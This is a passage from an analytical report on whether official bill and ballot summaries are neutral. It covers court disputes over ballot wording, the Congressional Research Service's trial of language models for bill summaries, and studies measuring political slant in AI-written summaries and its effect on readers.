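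There is good evidence that "unborn human being" was one side's term. Timmer pointed out that only the arguments against the measure, among those later printed in the voter pamphlet, used terms such as "human being" and "unborn child". House Speaker Ben Toma, a member of the Council, had acknowledged at its meeting that both "unborn human being" and "fetus" were charged terms. Toma thought using both would be balanced, but Arizona's courts had already rejected the idea that one partisan passage can cancel out another. KJZZ (2024) reported that after the Supreme Court's order, Toma praised the existing law because it "protects unborn children".

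The Council could have avoided both terms by writing that state law prohibits most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, which is shorter and would cover the same abortions. The Attorney General had suggested "pregnancy", and the campaign did not object. The Supreme Court declined to consider this option because the campaign had barely argued for it. The "pregnancy" wording seems clearly better than either side's preferred wording, and it weakens King's claim that the Council had taken the only clear path to impartiality.

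Copying the source's words therefore helps keep a summary faithful but doesn't make it neutral. Ohio's sponsors, for example, would have gained from a summary that repeated their promise to ban gerrymandering. But banning copying would be a mistake, because replacement wording can change the legal meaning or introduce the other side's vocabulary.

A workable instruction for a language model would be to keep a disputed legal term only if replacing it would change what the sentence covers. The model should then mark the term as the law's own, as CRS did when it put "aliens under federal law" in brackets. The Arizona analysis had no quotation marks around "unborn human being", so most readers could not have known that the phrase came from a statute. The model should use a plain description when one covers the same cases, as "15 weeks of pregnancy" does.

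### Party lines, and the summaries that nobody challenges

In Ohio, the judges split along party lines. The Athens County Independent (2024) reported that the court's three Democratic justices dissented from a decision that mostly upheld the work of a Republican-controlled board. Anyone citing the ruling as an example of neutral wording would have to explain why none of the court's Democrats fully accepted it.

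Party does not explain every decision. All of Arizona's sitting justices in April 2024 were Republican appointees, according to AZ Luminaria's *Abortion banned again as Arizona Supreme Court upholds 160-year-old law* (2024), yet two of them dissented over the phrase "unborn human being". Utah's five justices were also Republican appointees, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Amendment D ballot language would have misled voters, Utah Supreme Court says* (2024). They ruled unanimously against the legislature, even though the state's Republican Party had filed a brief supporting it. A ruling is probably more convincing when judges reject a text that their own party supports.

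Like the disputes over bill summaries, these cases can't show how often summaries are slanted, because they concern abortion, redistricting and the power of initiatives, on which organised groups have lawyers ready. In Missouri, Fitz-James sued again over a 2025 proposal to repeal the abortion amendment, and the complaint covered its summary too, according to FindLaw.

Judges usually consider only the faults that challengers raise. Utah's ballot text also omitted the part of Amendment D that specified how the people could exercise their right to reform the government, but nobody sued over that omission, so the court did not rule on it. Judges also often have little time. Utah's trial judge held a hearing one afternoon and ruled the next morning because the ballots were about to go to the printer.

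The tests also depend on how judges imagine a reasonable voter, and none of these courts relied on an experiment with real voters. Arizona's measure passed despite the phrase "unborn human being" in its official summary, but it might have won by more without it. To measure the phrase's effect, researchers would have to show different wordings to similar groups of people and compare their answers.

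## Trials of language models on bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tested whether language models could write its bill summaries, and it rejected nearly all of the summaries they produced. Its director, Karen Donfried, described the trial to the Committee on House Administration on 25 June 2026. The models were old by then, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The trial is still worth examining closely, because Congress has discussed the result as if it were new and CRS has published so little about how it reached that result.

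### The CRS trial

CRS ran the trial with LC Labs, a group at the Library of Congress that experiments with new technology. Six language models produced about 3,000 summaries of roughly 1,000 bills. In *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, his testimony to Senate appropriators, the Acting Librarian of Congress reported that CRS found less than 3 per cent of the summaries acceptable (Newlen, 2026).

At most 90 summaries were therefore acceptable. Even if each covered a different bill, more than 900 of the bills had no acceptable summary from any model.

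Having every model summarise every bill would have produced 6,000 summaries, but on average each bill got three summaries and each model covered about 500 bills. CRS does not appear to have explained how it divided the work, or to have named the models and given a score for each. One model could have passed nearly 18 per cent of the time while the other five failed on every bill, and the overall figure would be the same. An office choosing a model would want to know whether the models differed this much.

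### When the tests took place

FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS tested the models "over two years". First Branch Forecast reports instead that Donfried's written testimony dated the tests to fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), and that "two years" was the period in which companies had released the products.

Earlier documents fit the second account better. In October 2023, a report in the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) noted that LC Labs was already experimenting with bill summaries. In March 2024 Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told the committee about a process "to develop five models", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that CRS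 hoped eventually to use the models' summaries on Congress.gov. By July the Committee on House Administration (2024) was encouraging the Library to prioritize this use of AI.

The number of models rose from five to six at some point, and CRS seems to have tested existing products instead of developing its own. Donfried probably meant the two years before the tests. The period can't be counted back from the hearing, because only products released in the last few months of fiscal 2024 would fall within it. If the tests ended in September 2024, every model in the trial is now more than two years old.

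The Library publicised the result while asking for money. In his written statement to House appropriators in March 2026, Newlen called bill summaries the Library's top priority for AI but did not mention the trial. In the Senate version two months later, he added the trial to his argument for a new AI platform. He also warned that AI was advancing so fast that CRS's plan for using it would "very likely become obsolete" if work did not begin in fiscal 2027. By that reasoning, the trial is already out of date, since it tested models from 2024 or earlier.

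Some members of the committee treated the figure as a judgment of AI in general. FedScoop describes them as "stunned", and Representative Julie Johnson said the result showed that policymakers can't have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Her advice is sensible, but a test of the models that staff use now would support it better.

### What the 3 per cent figure measures

The pass rate depends on the standard as well as the models. CRS asked whether each summary was fit to publish, judging it on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Presumably a summary had to satisfy all four. If so, a low overall rate is compatible with much better results on each standard. For example, a model that met each standard 42 per cent of the time, with failures independent of one another, would meet all four only about 3 per cent of the time:

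0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.03

The overall rate would also be the same if 97 per cent of the summaries contained a factual error and none were slanted. CRS does not appear to have published the number of failures on each standard, so readers can't tell whether the models had a problem with neutrality. If the only problem was accuracy, an office would need a better way to check summaries against bills. It would also need rules about loaded terms and the choice of provisions if many summaries failed on objectivity.

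Donfried's public remarks suggest that the problem was accuracy. She told the Committee on House Administration that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis". But she also listed bias among the risks of AI, and as a director explaining a failed trial, she may have mentioned only the trial's most obvious fault.

The roughly 2,900 rejected summaries would be more informative than the pass rate, because their errors could be sorted by which side they helped. If a model's errors mostly made Republican bills look harsh and Democratic bills look harmless, the model would have a slant that an accuracy score could not reveal.

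According to First Branch Forecast, Donfried said the task is hard partly because a CRS summary explains how a bill would change the law as well as what the bill contains. A model given only the bill may lack the information about existing law that this requires. CRS does not appear to have published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave the models the statutes that each bill amends.

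*Supercharged Summaries*, Irlbeck and Mittal's proposal for filling gaps on Congress.gov, suggests asking a model to summarise a bill "in the style of a Congressional Research Service analyst", followed by the bill's text. The prompt includes neither the rules behind that style nor the existing law the bill would change. A model could imitate a CRS summary convincingly and still get the legal change wrong.

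Since at least 2023, the House has had the Comparative Print Suite, which uses AI to help staff compare proposed legislation with current law, according to the Committee on House Administration. An office could give a model that comparison along with the bill. Testing each model with and without the comparison would show how many errors came from missing information and how many from misreading the text.

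First Branch Forecast reports that the trial also used the free versions of popular products. Companies usually keep their best models for paying customers, so even in 2024 CRS may have been able to get better results from a paid product, and the trial can't show whether one would have passed. Testing free products was still a reasonable first step for an office with a small technology budget, and it probably reflected what many congressional staff were using.

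### A low pass rate and the time it would save

CRS wants to summarise more bills with the same staff, so it needs to know how much time a model's draft saves. The pass rate doesn't measure that, because an analyst might reject one draft for a wrong date that takes a minute to fix and another for misreading the whole bill.

The Library of Congress (2026) reports in its budget request that CRS published 5,407 summaries in fiscal 2025. Divided among twelve analysts, that is about 450 each, or roughly four working hours per summary. Suppose that checking a model's draft takes half an hour and repairing a rejected one takes an hour (both times are invented). The table shows the average time per summary if analysts can repair every rejected draft, and if they have to rewrite each one from scratch, which takes the full four hours.

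| Share of drafts that pass | Rewrite rejected drafts | Repair rejected drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 1.0 hour |
| 90% | 0.9 hours | 0.6 hours |

At a pass rate of 3 per cent, using the model either wastes time or saves more than half of it, depending on how bad the rejected drafts are. If every rejected draft needs rewriting, the model saves time only if more than one draft in eight passes.

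The calculation assumes that analysts catch the errors. They may miss some, because a tired reader can be less inclined to check a fluent draft against the bill. Omissions are especially hard to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Analysts could catch more of them by listing a bill's main provisions before reading the draft, though this would take up some of the time saved.

### Testing current models

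CRS and the Library's technology office plan another comparison in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. FedScoop lists five products: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. FedScoop does not specify the tasks they will perform, so it is unclear whether the comparison will include bill summaries.

A test result for a product name such as "Copilot" would be of little use a year later unless CRS also recorded the model, its version and its settings. Each company sells several models under one brand and replaces them often, and Perplexity and Copilot can run on other companies' models.

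CRS could rerun the trial on the original 1,000 bills to measure progress directly. But analysts have probably published summaries of many of those bills, and newer models may have been trained on them. A model could then pass by repeating a published summary instead of working from the bill's text. CRS could avoid this by adding newly introduced bills and having the models summarise them before its analysts publish their own summaries.

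CRS could release most of this material, because the bills are public and a model's summary of a bill contains nothing about what any member has asked CRS. With the prompts, the summaries and the reviewers' judgments, outsiders could work out why the earlier models failed and test new ones against the same standards. The Library of Congress already says that its proposed platform would produce datasets for outside training and evaluation. The 3,000 graded summaries would be a good first release and would not require a new platform.

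### From writing summaries to assisting analysts

After the trial, CRS stopped trying to have a model write whole summaries. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that "maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate". CRS instead broke the analysts' work into steps and looked for steps that software could speed up. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it worked out a detailed plan for its seven uses of AI, with estimates of costs and time saved.

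The only step Donfried described in detail was telling analysts which bills are heading for the floor. A mistake there is easy to correct and puts no false statement into a summary. But the task may not need a language model. The majority leader announces the House's floor schedule, and a simple program could match the announced bills against a list of bills without summaries. A model would add more if it could predict weeks ahead which bills will reach the floor.

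Other steps carry more risk, even if a person writes every word. Suppose a tool listed only the photo identification requirement and the free card as the main provisions of the invented voter identification bill. An analyst who relied on that list would write summary B, which leaves out the end of same-day registration. The published text would count as human work, although its slant came from the model. An office that uses AI this way should test the tool's lists for balance, as it would test a finished summary.

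Donfried told Representative Stephanie Bice that CRS could return to producing machine-written summaries if the Library of Congress got money for its platform and trained a model on legislative data. The Library argues that a model trained on its own data would do better than a general product.

Decades of published summaries would provide plenty of training examples. They reflect thousands of decisions about which provisions matter, and no written rule has explained how to make them. A model trained on these summaries might learn what analysts know by habit. It would also learn any slant in those habits, and nobody could find it by reading, as they could a slant in a prompt. The office would still need written rules to judge the results.

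The platform would cost about $5.4 million a year. CRS would get $1.6 million of that, along with five new posts, all for data scientists. Their pay would total $1.21 million, which would probably hire at least five more summary analysts instead. At 450 summaries each, those analysts would write about 2,250 more a year, an increase of roughly 40 per cent. The data scientists would also work on other projects, and a good tool could help every analyst, so the plan may still be the better investment. But CRS should have to show that the plan would produce more than the extra analysts would.

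CRS already uses an AI tool to summarise public comments on proposed regulations and estimate whether each is favourable or hostile. A single error matters less here than in a bill summary, because one misread comment among thousands barely changes the overall results, whereas one wrong sentence about a bill may mislead everyone who reads it.

### The critics' reply

The newsletter First Branch Forecast gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that nobody can evaluate the 3 per cent figure without knowing how CRS ran the tests, and asks whether newer versions of the products would do better. It also points out that the hearing did not cover improvements that need no AI.

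More broadly, the writers complain that CRS demands a certainty no tool can offer. They argue that people who can't get information from official sources look elsewhere. They would prefer CRS to publish the best analysis it can within its limits, explain how reliable it is, and let congressional staff draw their own conclusions. The American Governance Institute, which publishes the newsletter, made a similar case in a letter to the committee before the hearing, calling for CRS to become more agile and transparent while protecting confidential work (AGI 2026).

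According to FedScoop, Donfried answered that Congress needs sources it can trust, especially when so much other information is unreliable. She wants to keep a "highly skilled human in the loop" and said that CRS mostly needs help with bills that don't reach the floor.

The critics are right that CRS should disclose its method, and CRS has given no good reason for withholding it. The critics' case for publishing less certain work is weaker for bill summaries than for lists of related bills, their main concern. A list can show how closely two bills match, and a reader can open both to check. Readers cannot tell which sentences in a summary are false just by reading it, and a warning that the text is 90 per cent reliable would not help them find the errors.

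A bill in the backlog has no CRS summary, so without a machine's draft, readers would often rely on a chatbot's answer that no analyst has seen. Under Irlbeck and Mittal's proposal, analysts would approve each machine-written summary before publication, and Congress.gov would label it as machine-generated. This would be slower than automatic publication but would keep unchecked text off an official website.

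### Politico Pro and other outside tools

Commercial publishers moved faster than CRS. In January 2024, Politico announced AI-generated bill summaries for subscribers to Politico Pro, its policy news service. CRS reviewed some examples for accuracy, and Newlen told the House committee that they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop. Newlen called this "a good caution" for CRS's own plans.

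This review was a much weaker test than CRS's later one. Newlen did not say how many examples CRS reviewed, how it chose them or what the errors were. CRS also had some reason to be strict, because it was judging a product that did CRS's own job. But the review shows that a publisher was selling machine-written summaries to people who follow legislation professionally while CRS thought the examples it saw were not accurate enough.

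The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, was more cautious with a tool that students at Carnegie Mellon built. The tool summarises and analyses bills using ten years of legislation from Congress.gov. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Simplifying Capitol Hill*, several offices and committees had asked for access, but the tool sometimes invented information, so the centre limited it to a few users while working on the problem.

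The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, chose the narrower task of summarising the duties that new laws give it. It had late-stage prototypes by March 2024, FedScoop reported. The office knows what it is looking for, so a missing duty is plainly an error. That makes these summaries easier to check than general bill summaries, where whether a provision should have been included may be a matter of opinion.

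### Summaries written in congressional offices

Staff in members' offices have adopted chatbots without waiting for formal trials. One person told the Washington Examiner that about two-thirds of the staffers they had worked with had a ChatGPT account and used it daily. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said some staffers treat the chatbot like an intern, asking it to summarise reports or turn legislative text into talking points.

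Talking points are supposed to favour a side, so a model that writes persuasive ones is doing what the staffer asked. But if the staffer then uses the same text or conversation for a summary, it may favour that side too, and other members will read it as a description. Using a separate prompt in a new conversation for each task would reduce this risk.

Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment summary with "Claude responded" in its first line. The stray words suggest that nobody read that line carefully before the office sent it, and someone who missed them would probably also miss that a provision had been left out. They don't show that the rest of the summary was inaccurate or slanted.

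House guidance does little to prevent this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it bars staff from letting a chatbot finalise legislation and from giving it sensitive information about constituents. The ban on finalising legislation does not seem to cover a summary filed with an amendment, though many members may read only the summary. Most staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them. Some said chatbots occasionally invent bills that don't exist.

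Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than the House requires. Her staff must take training, may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final documents, and face unannounced spot checks. Spot checks could also be useful for summaries, especially if the checker compared the text with the bill, because checking only for AI use would flag accurate summaries written by a model and miss slanted ones written by a person.

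The two chambers also allow different tools. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that in September 2026 Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not the more advanced systems at the centre of debates about AI safety. We would therefore learn little about the summaries Senate staff produce from even an excellent result for the best available model. A useful trial would include the tools each chamber permits, with the kind of short prompts that busy staff write.

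State legislators may depend on these tools more than members of Congress do. Members of South Dakota's Senate have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation, according to the Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI. A legislator in Hulse's position gains more from a quick summary but has no full-time staff to check it against the bill.

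## Controlled studies of slant in summaries and its effect on readers

CRS does not appear to have published which side its rejected machine-written summaries favoured. Other researchers have measured slant in models' summaries of debates and news articles and tested whether slanted wording changes readers' minds. None of this work used bills, but anyone testing bill summaries can learn from its methods and mistakes.

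### Speakers who disappear from debate summaries

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 people from seven party groups. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small ones, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. All five are now more than a year old.

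The study measures whether each speaker's points survive by reconstructing them from the summary. A separate model reads only the summary and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to one speaker. Software then compares this list with the original speech using BERTScore, which rates how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. If the summary left the speaker out, there is nothing to reconstruct and the score is about zero.

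An invented debate about office spending shows why the extra step helps. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries.

| Summary of the debate | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo omitted | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

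Scoring the whole text ranks the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's positions. Scoring by speaker corrects the order, but the paraphrase beats the reversal by only 0.06. A speaker whose points the model reworded heavily could therefore score almost as badly as one it misrepresented. The reconstructions seem reliable, since three experts checked those of 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent accurate.

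Speaking order had the largest effect. The table gives the scores that the study's published equations predict for speakers at three points in a debate. "In steps" means the model summarised each speech separately, then wrote separate summaries of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and combined those four summaries.

| Model and method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
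| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Summarizing in steps represented speakers more equally, but partly because it represented the first speakers less well. The small models did much worse on whole debates and often left out speakers in the middle.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers. The instruction did not reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate, and the predicted score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps the model mentioned everyone briefly and had less room for each speaker's argument. An office that adds a fairness instruction to its prompt should test whether it works.

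Speakers of languages with less written material online also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some meaning, because translators often worked through a third language. The software that compares texts is also less accurate in these languages, so the models may not be the cause.

The effect of party was clearest in the Claude models, which represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than other speakers. Phi-4 did the same when it worked in steps. The gap came mostly from how much of each speech the summaries left out, rather than from false claims about what someone said. Summary B of the invented voter identification bill has the same fault, since it is accurate but omits one side's points.

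This party result is less certain than the result about speaking order. The calculation adjusts for when people spoke but not for how long, and a short speech is easier to fit into a summary than a long one. If left-of-centre members spoke more briefly, they would score better even if the model had no political bias. The study also has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether parliamentary staff would have treated the parties more equally.

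### Summaries of several news articles

In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), Huang, Maab and Yamagishi gave models several articles about the same event and asked for one summary. Their collection has 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which anyone can download. The models range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.

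For one test, they used only events with equal numbers of articles from each group. A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, then estimated how much of each summary was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. If the models had kept the balance, each share would have been about 0.33. These four models include the extremes:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
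| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 |

The centre's share was between 0.041 and 0.223 in all 13 models, and ten of them produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content. Larger models were not reliably fairer. In the Gemma family, for example, the gap between the largest and smallest shares across all events was 0.481 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.578 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

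The apparent lack of centrist content in the summaries may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Huang and colleagues measured the political mix of the source articles using ratings of their publishers, but measured that of the summaries using a classifier. If the classifier rarely labels text as centrist, centrist content will seem to be missing even from a perfect summary. Running the classifier on the source articles too would show how much of the gap it causes. The publisher ratings are also crude, since a left-leaning newspaper also publishes plain factual reports.

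Another study of news summaries reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise 1,000 articles and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify the summaries' political slant. Gemini often labelled summaries centrist, even when the prompt asked for a left-leaning or right-leaning one. But models are poor judges of political slant. In a separate test on 12,000 articles already labelled left, centre or right, the best of the nine matched the label only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

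Models used to judge slant may also err more towards one side. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2 per cent of far-right content. An office that relied on such a judge could change neutral summaries to remove slant they didn't have.

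The news study also tested four prompts meant to make summaries fairer. The most consistent one gave step-by-step instructions to identify the different viewpoints and represent them in proportion. But all three model families left out more of the people and organisations in the articles when they followed fairness instructions. Telling the models each publisher's political leaning lowered the quality of their summaries. This is a small piece of evidence for removing the sponsor's party from a bill before a model reads it.

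The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of 195 comparisons, unlike the order of the speeches in the debates. The inputs were shorter, at under 5,000 words, with about four articles per event compared with about 25 speeches per debate. Order may matter only for long inputs, such as long bills.

### The 2024 study of "neutral" summaries

In an earlier study, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) tested whether models favor one side when nobody asks them to. They collected 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and had four models each write a default summary of every article, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The models were LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2, all long out of date.

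The study then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. A classifier that can't tell two sets apart is right about half the time, so low accuracy means that the sets are similar. The study's index subtracts one accuracy from the other:

Index = accuracy for Democratic against default − accuracy for Republican against default

If the accuracies were 60 and 65 per cent, for example, the index would be −5, meaning the default was closer to the Democratic version. The average across all models and topics was −2.83. PaLM 2 had the most negative value, −9.49 on guns, while Vicuna averaged −0.04 and leaned slightly Republican on guns and healthcare.

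Most of these differences are small, and they depend on how the models portray each party. Suppose a model's Democratic version is two units to the left of an article and its Republican version is four units to the right. A summary that matched the article exactly would be closer to the Democratic version, so the index would show a Democratic lean, when the actual fault is that the model exaggerates Republican views more than Democratic ones. The index also doesn't account for the slant of the articles, so a faithful summary of a left-leaning article could count as evidence that the model is biased.

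### Choosing a baseline for "neutral"

All of these studies need a baseline for what a neutral summary would look like, but they chose different ones, and the choice can reverse a study's conclusion about slant. One baseline gives each side an equal share of the summary, another gives each side a share proportional to its share of the source, and a third is the midpoint between a left version and a right version.

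Suppose a model reads ten articles about a bill, six of them left-leaning, two centrist and two right-leaning. Here are three possible summaries of 30 sentences each:

| Summary | Left | Centre | Right | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the articles | 18 | 6 | 6 | Slanted left | Neutral | Slanted left |
| Equal space | 10 | 10 | 10 | Neutral | Slanted right | Neutral |
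| Two camps only | 15 | 0 | 15 | Omits the centre | Slanted right | Neutral |

No summary could pass all three tests, because the articles themselves are unbalanced. Whatever the model wrote, someone who wanted to accuse it of bias could find a baseline that supported the accusation.

The same conflict appears in real results from Huang and colleagues, who scored their models on both equal and proportional shares. In all three families, the model with the most equal shares was furthest from the mix in the source articles. Qwen's largest model, for example, ranked first in its family for fairness on one measure and last on the other. This may be partly because the two scores use the classifier in different ways, but a developer could make the same model look good or bad by choosing which score to publish.

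The midpoint can come from real news coverage instead of a model's imitation of partisans. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 events with left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same events. Summaries that strongly resembled both sides' reports tended to be closer to the right's, while those that moderately resembled both tended to be closer to the left's. But a summary can resemble a report because both mention the same people and places, regardless of political slant.

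Researchers can also measure slant by comparing a summary with its source article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 articles with summaries from the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. A language model rated the stance of each text. The browsers usually kept neutral articles neutral and toned down many partisan ones, but they treated the parties differently. On average, 41.2 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, against 22.6 per cent of articles hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 per cent.

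The browsers softened a larger share of the articles favourable to Republicans (about 340 of 835) than of the hostile ones (about 950 of 4,203), which by itself would disadvantage Republicans. But they softened more hostile articles in total, so someone who read all the summaries would have met less criticism of Republicans than in the original articles. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference in rates may reflect how writers express each stance. For example, if praise is mostly in the adjectives and criticism is mostly in the events reported, a summary that cuts adjectives will remove more praise than criticism.

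The study counts toning down as an improvement, which is also debatable, because a reader who asks for a summary of an opinion column may want to know how angry the writer was. For a bill, toning down matters mainly in passages such as titles and statements of purpose, where the sponsor is making an argument.

Matched-pair tests, which compare how a model treats two texts that differ only in political direction, avoid much of this difficulty because testers can require equal treatment without deciding how much space each side deserves. The method can't catch a fault that affects both texts equally, such as vagueness, and some bills have no convincing counterpart. But it would show whether the browsers soften praise of Republicans more than praise of Democrats, because the praise would be worded identically in both texts.

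### Effects on opinions and votes

Slant in an official summary matters more if it changes what people do. The closest evidence comes from ballot wording, since a ballot summary is also a short official account of a proposed law. Campaigners have long treated a ballot question's title as an important way to rally support, according to The Journalist's Resource, and disputes over wording have led to many legal battles.

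The wording of a ballot question can affect support for it even on a fairly dry subject. In 2016 Pennsylvania voted on raising the retirement age for judges, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit argued that the legislature's wording told voters too little. The Franklin & Marshall Poll gave different groups different wordings of the question and found that support varied with the wording.

Information about current law can account for some of these effects. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned different wordings for five policies that affect the rights of minorities. Wording that drew on people's preference for the status quo changed support by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the effect was largest among the least informed people. Explaining the current law, as Colorado advises, makes a change easier to understand, but it may also make some readers more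 reluctant to accept it. An office that explains the current law for one party's bills should therefore do the same for the other's.

The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to support a ballot measure when it used common words. The experiment used 40 measures from real state elections, chosen because they had no obvious partisan slant and little news coverage. The proposed explanation is that people who find a text easy to read feel comfortable and attribute that feeling to the proposal.

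If that is right, readability can be a source of slant. A summary that scores 75 on Oregon's readability test may win more support for its bill than one that scores 60, although both pass and neither contains a loaded term. A checker could use a simple program to compare the average scores of summaries of each party's bills.

Surveys probably exaggerate the effect of wording in a well-publicised campaign, because voters in a real election also see advertisements and endorsements. In 2010 Fresno County, California, failed to make court-ordered changes to the wording of two propositions, so its voters read different text from everyone else in the state. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, used this mistake to examine, with real votes, how far campaigns limit the effect of wording. Most bills never get a campaign, so their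 readers have little besides the summary to rely on.

AI summaries can also shift readers' opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results about four disputed health topics to 2,004 people. The pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no AI summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

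Support for policies changed by a statistically significant amount only when the summary emphasised harms. The difference in effect between these summaries and those emphasising benefits was not itself statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that emphasising harms is more persuasive. The summaries also took a side on purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence about summaries that attempt to be neutral.

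A study of GPT-4o's ordinary output is a better comparison for bill summaries. Matthew Shu and colleagues asked 1,912 people to read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in GPT-4o's default summaries or in the corresponding Wikipedia entries. People who read the default summaries gave more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers call the effects "modest" but warn that they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The result would look the same if GPT-4o were neutral and the Wikipedia entries leaned right.

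### Whether left and right readers see the same slant

A test that relies on readers works only if supporters of different parties can agree on which text is slanted. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Unlike AI developers who run their own bias tests, these readers had no stake in the result. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that both groups saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions.

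This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use Pennsylvania's rule that readers should not be able to tell what the writer thinks of a bill. Democrats did not call the models right-wing, as they would have if partisans saw only hostility to their own side. But the study pooled 180,126 judgments, and agreement about a model's overall slant doesn't mean a small panel would agree about one summary.

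In the study, readers judged answers to political questions, not summaries of a text. A model whose answers seem slanted may still summarise a bill fairly, or the reverse, so an office would have to ask readers about the summaries themselves.

A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived, especially among Republicans. In the debate study, by contrast, an instruction to treat speakers equally did not help. Changing the tone of an answer may be easier for a model than keeping track of 25 speakers.

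Changing the vocabulary does not always reduce the bias readers perceive, though. In the first of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder ones but kept the structure of the story. Conservative readers did not see it as less biased against them. A different intervention in the second experiment did reduce the bias they perceived. Replacing "strips away" with "repeals" is still worth doing in a bill summary, but it may not satisfy a reader who objects to what the summary leaves out.

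The same paper gives a strong reason to test summaries on real readers. It asked six models to respond as readers would, and all six predicted that the milder words would work. An office that tested its summaries on simulated Republicans and Democrats could approve changes that real ones would not notice.

A reputation for bias can also make accurate text less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how well a chatbot could correct people's misconceptions about policy. Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. A member of Congress who called a summariser partisan could therefore make its accurate summaries less useful, even if the accusation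 was false.

### How far the findings apply to bills

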